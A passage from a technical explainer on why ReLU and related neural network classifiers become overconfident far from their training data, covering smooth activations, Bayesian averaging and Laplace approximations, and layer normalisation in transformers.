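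The bump based on ‖x − c‖₁ is zero far from c because the second-layer unit is off, not because terms cancel. The unit's input, 1 − ‖x − c‖₁, goes to minus infinity in every direction, and it still does after a small change to the weights.

Suppose every weight in a single bump changes by at most δ. At an input x far from the centre, the input to each first-layer unit changes by at most δ‖x‖₁, apart from a constant. The outputs of the 2d first-layer units originally summed to roughly ‖x‖₁, so they now sum to at least (1 − 2dδ)‖x‖₁, again apart from a constant. The second layer multiplies each output by a weight of at least 1 − δ and subtracts it, so the second-layer unit's input still goes to minus infinity if δ is less than 1/(2d).

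In the ten-class network, each second-layer unit also receives small contributions from the other bumps, so the tolerance is smaller but not zero. Changes to the output biases have little effect. If each bias changes by at most 0.01, the confidence far from the training data is at most 0.102 instead of 0.1.

A neighbourhood of weight settings with positive volume in the space of all weights therefore avoids overconfidence. *Local and global topological complexity measures OF ReLU neural network functions* (2022) proves a related result. For every architecture of depth two or more, a positive-volume set of weights gives functions that fail a standard regularity condition because their output is constant in some regions. Having a constant region somewhere is a much weaker property than having constant logits in every direction far from the data.

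Hein and colleagues' claim that only a new architecture can solve the problem is therefore too strong if it is about what ReLU networks can represent. They also said, more carefully, that identical rows in every unbounded region seem impossible unless someone enforces them explicitly. The bump network is consistent with that, since someone has to design it. They called the question of how to enforce the condition during training completely open.

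### Why training doesn't find these networks

In the clipping example, the logit stays flat beyond x = 3 only because of the unit ReLU(x − 3). If all the training data lie between −2 and 2, this unit is off for every training example, so its weights have no effect on the loss and receive no gradient. If training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the unit's weights gradually shrink towards zero.

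The bump network's units are active on the training data, but the loss still doesn't reward them for switching off farther out. A network that separates two classes with one straight boundary may fit the same data equally well, and its logit gap grows without bound on both sides.

Weight penalties may also discourage functions that vanish far from the training data. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) measures how large the weights of a one-hidden-layer network must be to represent a given function when the number of units is unlimited. With two or more inputs, this measure is infinite for a typical piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded set, and the paper reports no known example where it is finite. The result doesn't cover networks with two hidden layers, which can represent the bump above with moderate weights.

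Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks of any depth, trained by gradient descent with squared loss. Without layer normalisation, such a network with ReLU activations can learn only functions that grow without bound. They proved that for some training sets the average prediction of the trained networks becomes arbitrarily large far from the data. They chose training sets for which the growth due to different examples cannot cancel, so the proof doesn't cover every training set. In small experiments with finite networks, the predictions usually continued the trend they had at the edge of the data.

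Hein and colleagues also tested training networks explicitly to have low confidence on noise. Their method, ACET, adds noise images to the training data, searches near each one for the version that gets the highest confidence, and penalises the confidence on that version. They then measured how much they had to scale up random noise to reach 99.9% confidence.

| Training set | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, ACET |
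|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Every network could still be driven to 99.9% confidence, which they took as evidence that training cannot prevent the problem. The digit network makes this conclusion less clear. By the rate formula, its scaling factor of 3 × 10¹⁵ corresponds to a slope gap of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the network was practically flat with no change of architecture. On CIFAR-100, ACET made no difference. All of ACET's training noise has pixel values between 0 and 1, so even this method never directly penalises confidence on greatly scaled-up inputs.

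### Deeper networks and other common layers

The theorem holds at any depth, because the proof relies only on there being finitely many convex regions. Adding layers can create more regions near the data, but the outermost ones still extend to infinity.

Depth affects how far away the network becomes certain. The matrix V is a product with one weight matrix per layer, so small differences in each layer compound. If each of 20 layers multiplies the slope gap by 1.1, the final gap is 6.7 times as large as it would be if every layer left it unchanged. If each layer multiplies it by 0.9, the final gap is 0.12 times as large. The scale needed for a given confidence is roughly inversely proportional to the slope gap, so the second network needs a scale about 55 times as large as the first. Depth can also move the start of the ray's last region farther out.

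The measurements above don't isolate this effect. Hein and colleagues used a small convolutional network for digits and a much deeper one for the other datasets, so depth, image type and number of classes all vary together.

Most other layers in image classifiers keep the network piecewise affine:

- A convolution is a linear layer that uses the same weights at many positions.
- A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, and the sum of two piecewise affine functions is piecewise affine.
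- Average pooling is linear. Max pooling takes the largest of several values and can be written with ReLU, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).
- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of zero, so the diagonal matrices contain that constant in place of the zeros.

Batch normalisation needs more care, because it works differently during training and at test time. In training, it subtracts the mean of the current batch of examples from each hidden value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Both depend on the inputs, so the result isn't piecewise affine. If we multiplied an entire batch by 1,000, normalising after the first linear layer would remove almost all of the change. At test time, the layer uses a mean and standard deviation stored from training. It then subtracts one constant and divides by another, which is an affine operation, and the theorem applies.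 A single input that is 1,000 times too large stays too large. (Layer normalisation recomputes its statistics for every input even at test time, so the proof doesn't cover it.)

### GELU and SiLU

Many modern networks, including most transformers, use smooth variants of ReLU. For an input t, GELU is tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. SiLU, also known as Swish, is t/(1 + exp(−t)). Both are close to t for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. Networks that use them have no linear regions, so the original proof doesn't apply.

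Ulmer and Cinà left the GELU case open in 2021. Ulmer's 2024 thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, again states the results for ReLU networks. Nobody appears to have published a proof for GELU classifiers since, but a short argument settles the question.

The argument relies on how close the activations are to ReLU. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives the exact differences:

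|GELU(t) − ReLU(t)| = |t|(1 − Φ(|t|)) and |SiLU(t) − ReLU(t)| = |t| / (1 + exp(|t|)).

GELU differs from ReLU by at most 0.17, and SiLU by at most 0.28. Both differences approach zero for large inputs. For GELU, this follows because *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the difference at input t is smaller than the normal density at t.

Let f be the logits of a GELU or SiLU network. Let F be the logits of the network with the same weights but with ReLU activations and no biases. We want to show that

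f(αx)/α → F(x) as α → ∞.

1. At the input layer, αx/α = x, so the two networks agree.
2. Suppose they agree in the limit at some layer, so that the GELU network's hidden vector divided by α tends to a vector r. The next layer multiplies by its weights W and adds its biases b. After division by α, the biases vanish and the result tends to Wr.
3. Using GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU changes each value by at most 0.28. Division by α removes this difference too.
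4. ReLU satisfies ReLU(αt) = α ReLU(t) for positive α, so the layer's output divided by α tends to ReLU(Wr). This is exactly what the bias-free ReLU network computes.

The result follows from repeating steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer and then applying the final linear layer. If F(x) has a unique largest component, the same component of f(αx) exceeds every other by an amount that grows in proportion to α, so the confidence tends to 1.

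The approach is as fast as for ReLU. Each layer adds only a bounded error, so some constant B satisfies |fₖ(αx) − αFₖ(x)| ≤ B for every class k. If the largest component of F(x) exceeds the others by at least m, then

confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(2B − αm)).

The condition on rows also carries over. The bias-free network F is a ReLU network, and if its matrices have no identical rows, F(x) has a unique largest component for almost every x. The same proof works for softplus and ELU, which stay within a bounded distance of ReLU.

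Ziomek and colleagues had already proved the key property, that GELU and SiLU are "asymptotically positive 1-homogeneous", meaning that φ(λt)/λ tends to a function that scales like ReLU as λ grows. They used it to study infinitely wide networks rather than the confidence of a given classifier.

*Exactness at Inference* cautions that extending results from ReLU to smooth activations is "not automatic". A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a GELU network with one input can grow on both. In the paper's experiments, 14 of 15 networks trained to fit x² did so, because they contained units with positive input weights and units with negative ones. In one example with 64 hidden units, the contributions of the active units gave a slope of 5.50 on the right. By the proof above, the output at x = 200 should be about 200 × 5.50 = 1,100, and the measured output was 1.10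 × 10³.

In the remaining network, every input weight ended up positive, so its output became flat on the left. It had the worst fit of the networks its size. A trained network can therefore end up flat in some direction by chance, at least when it has a single input.

GELU networks can also avoid certainty by design. If we replace ReLU with GELU in the bump, the first layer computes GELU(t) + GELU(−t), which is close to |t| for large t. The input to the second-layer unit still goes to minus infinity, so its output tends to 0 and the class probabilities approach uniform. The probabilities cannot be exactly uniform outside a bounded set unless they are uniform everywhere. This is because, as Kratsios and Zamanlooy (2022) explain in *Do ReLU Networks Have An Edge When Approximating Compactly-Supported Functions?*, a network built from analytic activations, such as GELU, SiLU, tanh or sine,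 is itself an analytic function, and a non-zero analytic function cannot vanish everywhere outside a bounded set.

### Tanh, sigmoid and periodic activations

Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, and sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1. If the last hidden layer uses either, the logits are bounded and the confidence cannot tend to 1. If the first layer also uses tanh, each of its units tends to 1 or −1 along almost every ray, depending on the sign of w·x, so the layer's outputs and everything computed from them approach fixed values.

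The limiting confidence can still be so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter in practice. With tanh, the gap between two classes' logits can be as large as the sum of the absolute differences between their last-layer weights, plus the difference between their biases. If the last hidden layer has 100 units and the two classes' weights differ by 0.1 for each unit, the gap can reach 10, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.99995.

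The limit can also differ greatly from the network's output at the edge of the training data. *Exactness at Inference* fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a sigmoid network, whose output was about 9 at the edges but levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Periodic activations such as sine are bounded too, but each unit in the first layer keeps oscillating as an input moves along a ray, so in general the confidence does not converge. It also keeps returning close to its earlier values, so a sine network that is 99% confident at one training example will be nearly that confident again at inputs arbitrarily far along the same ray.

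The table compares the activations in the one-input classifier from the previous section, whose logits are φ(x − 1) and φ(−x − 1), where φ is the activation.

| x | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Tanh | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.853 | 0.728 |
| 5 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.881 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.881 | 0.643 |
| 100 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.881 | 0.633 |

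GELU and SiLU are almost indistinguishable from ReLU by x = 5. Tanh is the most confident of the five at x = 2, but its confidence never rises above 0.881. Larger last-layer weights would raise that plateau.

Some researchers use periodic activations in Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of many possible weight settings. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) shows that these activations can make the network's prior, its distribution over functions before it sees any data, behave the same way everywhere in the input space. Away from the training data, the averaged prediction then returns to the prior, and uncertainty rises. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) found that priors fitted to a desired behaviour could lose it outside the training range, but that a periodic activation helped to preserve it. Each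 network in the average can still be confident far from the data, but uncertainty rises because the networks oscillate differently.

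## Does averaging over many networks remove the overconfidence?

Averaging lowers confidence far from the training data only to the extent that the networks predict different classes there. As an input moves away along a ray, each network's confidence in one class approaches 1, so the averaged confidence approaches the share of networks that predict the most common class. With a normal distribution over the weights, that share is always below 1, but sometimes only negligibly. Lowering the confidence to that of a uniform prediction requires extra uncertainty that grows faster than the logits.

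The networks considered so far each had one fixed set of weights. Many other weight settings would fit the same training data about as well, and they can disagree elsewhere. Bayesian networks therefore average the class probabilities over a distribution of weights. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a large network, so practitioners use cheaper substitutes:

- A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks with the same architecture, which someone trains separately from different random starting weights.
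- *Monte Carlo dropout*, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2015, runs one network many times and switches off a random set of hidden units each time.
- A *Laplace approximation* starts from one trained network and puts a normal distribution around its weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would raise the training loss steeply, and wide where it would hardly matter.

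### Two results that seem to disagree

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a normal distribution over the weights keeps the asymptotic confidence of a binary ReLU classifier below 1. A last-layer Gaussian approximation, which treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain, is enough. Their title says that being Bayesian "fixes overconfidence". A year later, the title of Ulmer and Cinà's paper said that uncertainty estimation with ReLU classifiers "fails at reliable OOD detection". Their Theorem 1 covers ensembles, dropout and similar methods. As one feature grows, four common uncertainty scores all converge to fixed values:

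- the maximum probability, which is the confidence of the average;
- the class variance, which measures how much the members' probabilities differ;
- the predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the classes;
- the mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the members' own average entropy, and so isolates their disagreement.

The two theorems are compatible, because confidence can settle at 0.5 as well as at 1. Ulmer and Cinà even list Kristiadi and colleagues' approach among the possible remedies. Whether the averaged prediction is overconfident depends on the value at which its confidence settles, which we can work out by counting the networks' votes for each class.

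Along almost every ray, a ReLU network's probability for one class tends to 1. Call that class the network's vote. The average over several networks then tends to the share of votes that each class receives. If five members split 3 to 2, the confidence tends to 0.6, and if all five agree, it tends to 1. The other scores follow from the same count:

| Votes | Confidence | Class variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
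|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

The highest possible entropy for two classes is 0.693. The last two columns are equal because each network's prediction is certain, so all the uncertainty in the average comes from disagreement between networks.

A small ensemble can only estimate confidence coarsely. With five members, the asymptotic confidence can't be below 0.6 for two classes, or below 0.2 for any number of classes. The members may also all agree by chance. If each independently had a 90% chance of voting for the first class, all five would do so on 59% of such rays, and the ensemble's asymptotic confidence there would be 1, even though only 90% of networks would vote for that class.

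Ensemble members trained on the same data often agree for reasons other than chance. Ulmer and Cinà trained small classifiers on 500 points in two interlocking half-moons and mapped their uncertainty far beyond those points. Dropout and an ordinary ensemble both had large, open-ended regions of constant certainty. These regions were much less apparent for an *anchored* ensemble, which is trained in a way that encourages its members to differ.

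Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, a follow-up to their first paper, tested a deep ensemble on digits. Its average confidence on images of random noise was 99.9%, compared with 100.0% for a single network. The noise had ordinary pixel values, so the ensemble's members may not have reached their limiting confidence, but the average can only be that high if nearly all of them were almost certain of the same class.

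### A gap in the proof that the scores converge

Ulmer and Cinà express convergence through gradients. Their Proposition 1 states that, for a single network, the gradient of each class probability with respect to the input goes to zero as one feature grows, provided that V has no zero entries in the last region. That condition isn't sufficient. Take

V = [[1, 1], [1, 2]],

so that the logits are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. A network with the hidden units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) can have this V wherever both features are positive. The gap between the logits is x₂, whatever the value of x₁. At x₂ = 1, the second class has probability 0.731 however large x₁ becomes, and the derivative of that probability with respect to x₂ stays at 0.197. The gradient therefore doesn't vanish.

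The mistake is in Lemma 9 of their appendix A.4. The lemma lets one logit go to infinity and concludes that the derivatives of softmax go to zero. This is true if the other logits stay fixed, but here both logits grow at the same rate. With two classes, the derivative is p(1 − p), which depends only on the gap between the logits. Lemma 10 and the proof of Proposition 1 both rely on this step.

Proposition 1 is correct if it also includes the other condition from the paper's version of Hein and colleagues' theorem, that the growing feature's column has no repeated entries. As before, it would be enough to require that only one class has the largest slope. If several classes tie for the largest slope, the gradient vanishes only when their entire rows of V are identical.

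The conclusion of Theorem 1 holds without any condition on V. In the last region every logit is a linear function of α, so each member's probabilities converge even if some slopes tie. All four scores are continuous functions of those probabilities, so they converge too. In the counterexample, the confidence still converges, to 0.731. The counterexample refutes only the stronger claim that the prediction stops responding to small changes in the other features.

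### Why a normal distribution keeps the confidence below 1

With two classes, the network's confidence is σ(|f|), where f is the difference between its two logits and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). If only the last layer is uncertain, then f = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and w is a random weight vector with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.

The hidden layers form a ReLU network, so far enough along a ray their output is affine in α: φ(αx) = αu + c for some fixed vectors u and c. The mean and variance of f are then

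mean = α(μ·u) + μ·c and variance = (αu + c)ᵀ Σ (αu + c).

The mean grows in proportion to α and the variance in proportion to α². The standard deviation therefore also grows in proportion to α, and the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation approaches a constant. In a single network the standard deviation is zero, so nothing offsets the growing mean.

To turn the ratio into a confidence, Kristiadi and colleagues use a standard approximation for the average of σ over a normal distribution. It gives a confidence of σ(|z|), with

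z = mean / √(1 + (π/8) · variance).

As α grows, the 1 under the root and the terms with c become negligible, and

|z| → |μ·u| / √((π/8) uᵀΣu).

The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖u‖. The term uᵀΣu is at least λmin‖u‖², where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, or the variance of w in the direction in which it is least uncertain. The length of u cancels, which leaves

asymptotic confidence ≤ σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λmin)).

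For a normal distribution over all the layers' weights, the bound is derived using a linear approximation of the network around the trained weights. This bound has an extra factor in the denominator, which measures how strongly the network's slopes respond to changes in the weights. If that factor is zero, there is no guarantee.

We can compute the last-layer limit exactly by counting votes. Each draw of w counts as one vote for the class given by the sign of w·u, and w·u is normally distributed with mean μ·u and variance uᵀΣu. The leading class's share of the votes is therefore Φ(|μ·u| / √(uᵀΣu)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the mean is two standard deviations from zero, the exact limit is 0.977 and the approximation gives 0.960. At three standard deviations they are 0.9987 and 0.9917, so the approximation understates high confidence.

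The same argument covers more than two classes, a case for which Kristiadi and colleagues found it hard to extend their analysis. Suppose the covariance of the last layer's weights has no zero eigenvalue. Unless u is zero, the classes' slopes then have a joint normal distribution that gives every class some chance of having the largest slope. Each class gets some of the votes, so none gets all of them. (If u is zero, the logits stop growing, and the confidence stays below 1 anyway.)

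Averaging also works when all the layers are uncertain, without the linear approximation. Reversing the sign of every last-layer weight reverses the order of the slopes, so the top-ranked class becomes the bottom-ranked one. A normal distribution whose covariance has no zero eigenvalue gives positive probability to the weight settings near the reversed one, so the averaged networks can't all choose the same class.

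### How weak the bound can be

A bound below 1 can still be extremely close to 1. If ‖μ‖ = 2, the last-layer bound is 0.96 for λmin = 1 and 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ for λmin = 0.01. Lowering the bound to 0.6 would require a λmin of about 62. The standard deviation of the weights would then be nearly 8 in every direction, about four times the length of their mean.

A Laplace approximation tends to make λmin small. Each eigenvalue of its covariance matrix has the form

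σ₀² / (1 + σ₀²h),

where σ₀² is the variance of the weights before training and h is an eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The largest h gives λmin. If σ₀² is 1 and the largest h is 99, then λmin is 0.01, and even an unlimited σ₀² would raise it only to 1/99. The curvature is a sum with one term per training example, so it usually grows with the dataset, which pushes the bound towards 1.

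The bound has another weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss. It holds at every input, because the 1 under the root can only make |z| smaller. If the model is 99% confident about even one training example, the bound must be above 0.99. So the bound can rule out complete certainty, but it can't show that confidence is lower far from the data than near it.

Whether the confidence falls depends on u, the direction in which the hidden features grow. Suppose there are two hidden features, μ is (2, 0), and the two weights are independent with variances 0.01 and 4. The bound is again practically 1. The exact limit is also practically 1 for u = (1, 0), but it is 0.84 for u = (1, 1) and 0.54 for u = (1, 10). Confidence falls when scaling up the input increases features whose weights the training data hardly constrain.

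In a network without biases, φ(αx) = αφ(x), so scaling the input never changes the direction of the hidden features. |z| then increases steadily with α, so scaling up an input, even a training example, can only raise the averaged prediction's confidence towards its limit. With biases, the direction can change as the input is scaled, so the confidence can fall.

### What happened on scaled-up noise

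Kristiadi and colleagues tested the last-layer Laplace approximation on the pairs of easily confused classes described earlier, with noise images multiplied by 100. It reduced average confidence on this noise from at least 98.8% to between 50.6% and 53.5% for the three pairs of colour images, and to 67.5% for the pair of digits. It also reduced confidence on ordinary test images, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on the digits. Accuracy stayed the same because the approximation doesn't change which class is more probable. The AUROC for telling noise from test images was 0.936 or higher for all four pairs.

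The results varied much more when the experiment used all the classes and multiplied the noise by 2,000. Besides the last-layer version, the experiment included two approximations that cover all the layers. The diagonal version treats all weights as independent, while the Kronecker version includes correlations within each layer. The table gives the average confidence on the noise.

| Training set | Single network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
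|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the last-layer version's predictions came close to uniform. It took little extra time, predicting the CIFAR-10 test set in 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2, compared with 151 seconds for the Kronecker version. It failed on MNIST, where its confidence was 99.9% on the noise and 98.4% on real digits, and its AUROC was 0.096, far worse than guessing. Kristiadi and colleagues concluded that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data, which overstates the MNIST result. The digit network illustrates both theorems, since its confidence had settled below 1 but was still too high to signal a problem.

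The successes are also partly due to tuning. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance σ₀² to give high confidence on held-out images and low confidence on uniform noise with ordinary pixel values. They did not tune it on the scaled-up noise used for testing, but that noise was the same kind of image multiplied by a constant.

### Adding uncertainty that grows faster

A Bayesian network does not automatically become uncertain where it has no data, because uncertainty where data are scarce comes from the prior, which is what we assume before seeing any data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) shows this with a simple case, in which we estimate the probability of the first of two classes from a few observations and ignore any input features. If we start by treating all values of that probability as equally likely, our estimate is 1/2 before any observation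 and 2/3 after one observation of the first class. A method without a prior gives an estimate of 1 after that single observation.

A ReLU network with finitely many weights never returns to its prior, because the weights that fit the training data also determine the slopes in the outermost regions. The data therefore influence the networks' predictions at any distance. Kristiadi and colleagues' infinite-feature extension adds weights that the training data barely affect.

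For a single positive input x, imagine ReLU units of the form ReLU(x − c), with their bends c spaced evenly from 0 to infinity. Give each unit an independent random output weight with mean zero. A unit contributes nothing until x passes c, and after that the variance it contributes grows like (x − c)². If there were finitely many units, all of them would eventually be on and their total variance would grow like x², as in an ordinary Bayesian network. With infinitely many, new units keep switching on, and in the limit of ever closer spacing the total is

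σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3,

where σ² is a constant that sets the overall size. Nobody has to build these units. It is enough to draw a normal random number with this variance for each class and add it to that class's logit. With several input features, the method averages the cubic terms over the features, and mirror-image units cover negative values. The added variance is zero at the origin, so if we centre and scale the data to lie near it, predictions there hardly change.

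Along a ray, the mean logits grow like α and the new standard deviation grows like α^1.5. The ratio z therefore shrinks like 1/√α, and the confidence tends to 1/K for K classes. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this for any number of classes and any non-zero input, using the linear approximation and a multi-class form of the approximation for σ. Counting votes gives the same limit without either approximation. Far enough out, the random numbers dominate the logits, and since they have the same distribution for every class, each class has the largest logit in an equal share of the draws.

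The decline can be slow. The table shows a binary example in which f has mean α and variance α², and the extension adds a variance of 0.01α³.

| α | Confidence without the extension | Confidence with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.829 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0.831 | 0.756 |
| 1,000 | 0.831 | 0.618 |
| 10,000 | 0.831 | 0.540 |

A larger constant would speed this up but would also reduce confidence near the data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also add the same kind of variance to the hidden layers, where unfamiliar inputs may lie farther from the training data than they do in pixel space.

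On noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension reduced the average confidence of a Kronecker Laplace approximation from 64.5% to 29.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% for SVHN. Both datasets have ten classes, so the theorem predicts 10%. Most of the difference is probably because the average used only ten random draws. If ten draws each vote for one of ten classes uniformly at random, the class with the most votes receives 27.5% of them on average, which matches the SVHN result.

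The extension also helped on the digit noise with ordinary pixel values, where the deep ensemble had 99.9% confidence. A last-layer Laplace approximation had 95.7% confidence on this noise without the extension and 15.1% with it.

Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points on any of the four datasets, but calibration could worsen, depending on how σ² was tuned. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2.8 percentage points with the last-layer Laplace approximation alone. With the extension, it was 3.6 when σ² was tuned on ordinary held-out images and 12.5 when σ² was also tuned to give low confidence on noise. Since the theorem holds for any positive σ², tuning on ordinary images alone keeps the guarantee, though confidence may not fall until farther from the training data.

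### More recent evidence

Grefsrud and colleagues compared six methods on three synthetic datasets with two classes. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a loss designed to make its members disagree, Monte Carlo dropout, and *evidential* learning, in which a single network also estimates how much evidence supports its prediction. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data. None of the four neural methods consistently gave uncertain predictions away from the training data, and the ReLU models gave extreme probabilities there. A Gaussian process, which puts a distribution over functions, gave probabilities near 0.5 there. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three datasets, but the results match what vote counting implies for networks that mostly agree.

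The 2020 bound may not apply to newer approximations. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, proposes a normal distribution over the weights that has zero variance except in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the predictions on the training data unchanged. The thesis reports that this method achieves state-of-the-art calibration and out-of-distribution detection for large models, but adds that the computation required still keeps Bayesian methods from widespread use.

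For this distribution λmin is zero, so the bound is trivially 1, but the confidence may still settle well below that. Under the linear approximation, the variance of f grows like α² along a ray if any of the permitted weight changes affect the network's slope there. If none do, every sampled network has the same slope, so they all predict the same class far along the ray.

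## Does the result hold for transformers?

The result does not hold for transformers in the form that Hein and colleagues proved. Almost all transformers use layer normalisation, which discards the overall size of a vector, so scaling up an input eventually stops changing the output. If the last normalisation comes just before the class scores, the logit gap is bounded and the confidence cannot tend to 1. But in a network of ordinary width, the bound can still allow a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹², and the confidence on a greatly scaled-up input need not be low. Language models raise a different problem, because their input is text, which cannot be scaled up.

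### Attention and layer normalisation

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, and in an image classifier it is usually a small square patch of pixels. The network represents each token by a vector of d numbers, where d is the network's width, and a stack of blocks updates these vectors.

Each block has two parts. The first is *attention*, which lets a token collect information from the others. Linear maps turn the token's vector into a query q, and every token's vector into a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Token j then gets the score q·kⱼ/√dₕ, where dₕ is the dimension of the query. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and attention outputs the weighted average of the values. The second part is a small feedforward network, usually with GELU activations, that processes each token separately. Each part adds its output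 to the token's vector, and the running total is the token's *residual stream*.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector z using its own mean μ and variance σ²:

LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. According to *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), the original definition set ε to 0, and implementations add it for numerical stability. The original transformer normalised each stream after every addition. Most modern transformers are *pre-norm*, meaning they normalise the input to each part but not the stream itself.

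### Where the ReLU proof breaks

The proof for ReLU networks relies on the network being affine in each of finitely many regions. Attention isn't affine because it multiplies one function of the input by another, and layer normalisation isn't affine because it divides by a function of the input.

Attention alone would not prevent overconfidence. In a transformer with ReLU activations and no normalisation, multiplying all the token vectors by α makes the attention scores grow like α². If one token has the highest score, its weight therefore tends to 1 as α grows. The attention output is then practically that token's value vector, which also grows in proportion to α. Each layer's output, divided by α, approaches a fixed vector, as in the earlier argument for GELU. If one class has the largest entry in the final layer's fixed vector, the confidence tends to 1.

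Layer normalisation changes the outcome. The vector (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 it becomes (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Scaling the input to (1000, 2000, 6000) gives the same output, apart from the effect of ε.

### A ceiling on the logit gap

Standard transformers normalise the residual stream once more before the final linear layer. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) proved in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that this bounds the output for all inputs. The bound holds because normalisation limits the vector's length. The squared entries of z − μ sum to dσ², so dividing by √(σ² + ε) gives a vector of length at most √d. Multiplying by γ stretches it by a factor of at most max|γ|, and adding β lengthens it by at most ‖β‖. The final linear layer therefore receives a vector no longer than √d·max|γ| + ‖β‖.

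If that layer has weight vectors wₖ and wₗ for two classes and no biases, the gap between their logits is the inner product of wₖ − wₗ with the normalised vector, so

logit gap ≤ ‖wₖ − wₗ‖ (√d·max|γ| + ‖β‖).

Biases would add a constant. With γ = 1, β = 0 and weight vectors whose difference has length 1, the largest possible gap is √d. The table gives the resulting limits for two classes.

| Width d | Largest gap | 1 − confidence at that gap |
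|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16.0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 768 | 27.7 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,664 | 40.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |

In single-precision arithmetic a computer would round the last three confidences to exactly 1.

The bound is slightly loose, but anyone with the weights can compute the exact value. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the normalised vectors as points on an ellipsoid. Their entries also sum to zero before γ and β act. The largest gap over all such vectors is therefore √d·‖v‖ + (wₖ − wₗ)·β, where v is γ ⊙ (wₖ − wₗ) with its mean subtracted. The earlier layers may never produce the vector that attains this maximum, so even the exact value is only an upper limit on the gap that inputs can produce.

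We could lower the ceiling on confidence by keeping the weights small. At width 768, capping a two-class confidence at 0.9 would require ‖wₖ − wₗ‖ to be at most 0.079. But then confidence couldn't exceed 0.9 on even the clearest training examples.

The table also suggests that wider networks can become more extreme, and some evidence for this comes from inside a network. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, studied an image model that uses softmax weights to distribute tokens among many small subnetworks. They proved that if a softmax layer follows layer normalisation and its parameters stay fixed, its output approaches giving all the weight to one option as the width grows, barring ties. In training runs at widths from 384 to 1,664, the largest weights rose with width, and accuracy suffered at the largest widths. To address this, they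 rescaled the token vectors and the softmax layer's parameter vectors to length 1 and multiplied the scores by one learned number s. No two scores can then differ by more than 2|s|, whatever the width. These weights route tokens and are not class probabilities, but a classifier's final layer uses the same formula.

### Following a scaled-up image through the network

For a pre-norm transformer with real-valued inputs, a short argument shows that the confidence converges as the input grows. An upper bound on the logits alone does not guarantee this, because the confidence could keep fluctuating.

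A *vision transformer* maps each image patch i linearly to a vector uᵢ and adds a vector pᵢ that encodes the patch's position. Many such models also have a *class token*, which starts from the same learned vector for every image and is the only token the final layer uses. Multiplying the image by α changes patch i's starting vector to αuᵢ + pᵢ but leaves the class token's starting vector unchanged.

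Naim and colleagues write a stream in a pre-norm network as its starting vector plus the sum of the updates from all the blocks. The argument goes through the blocks in order.

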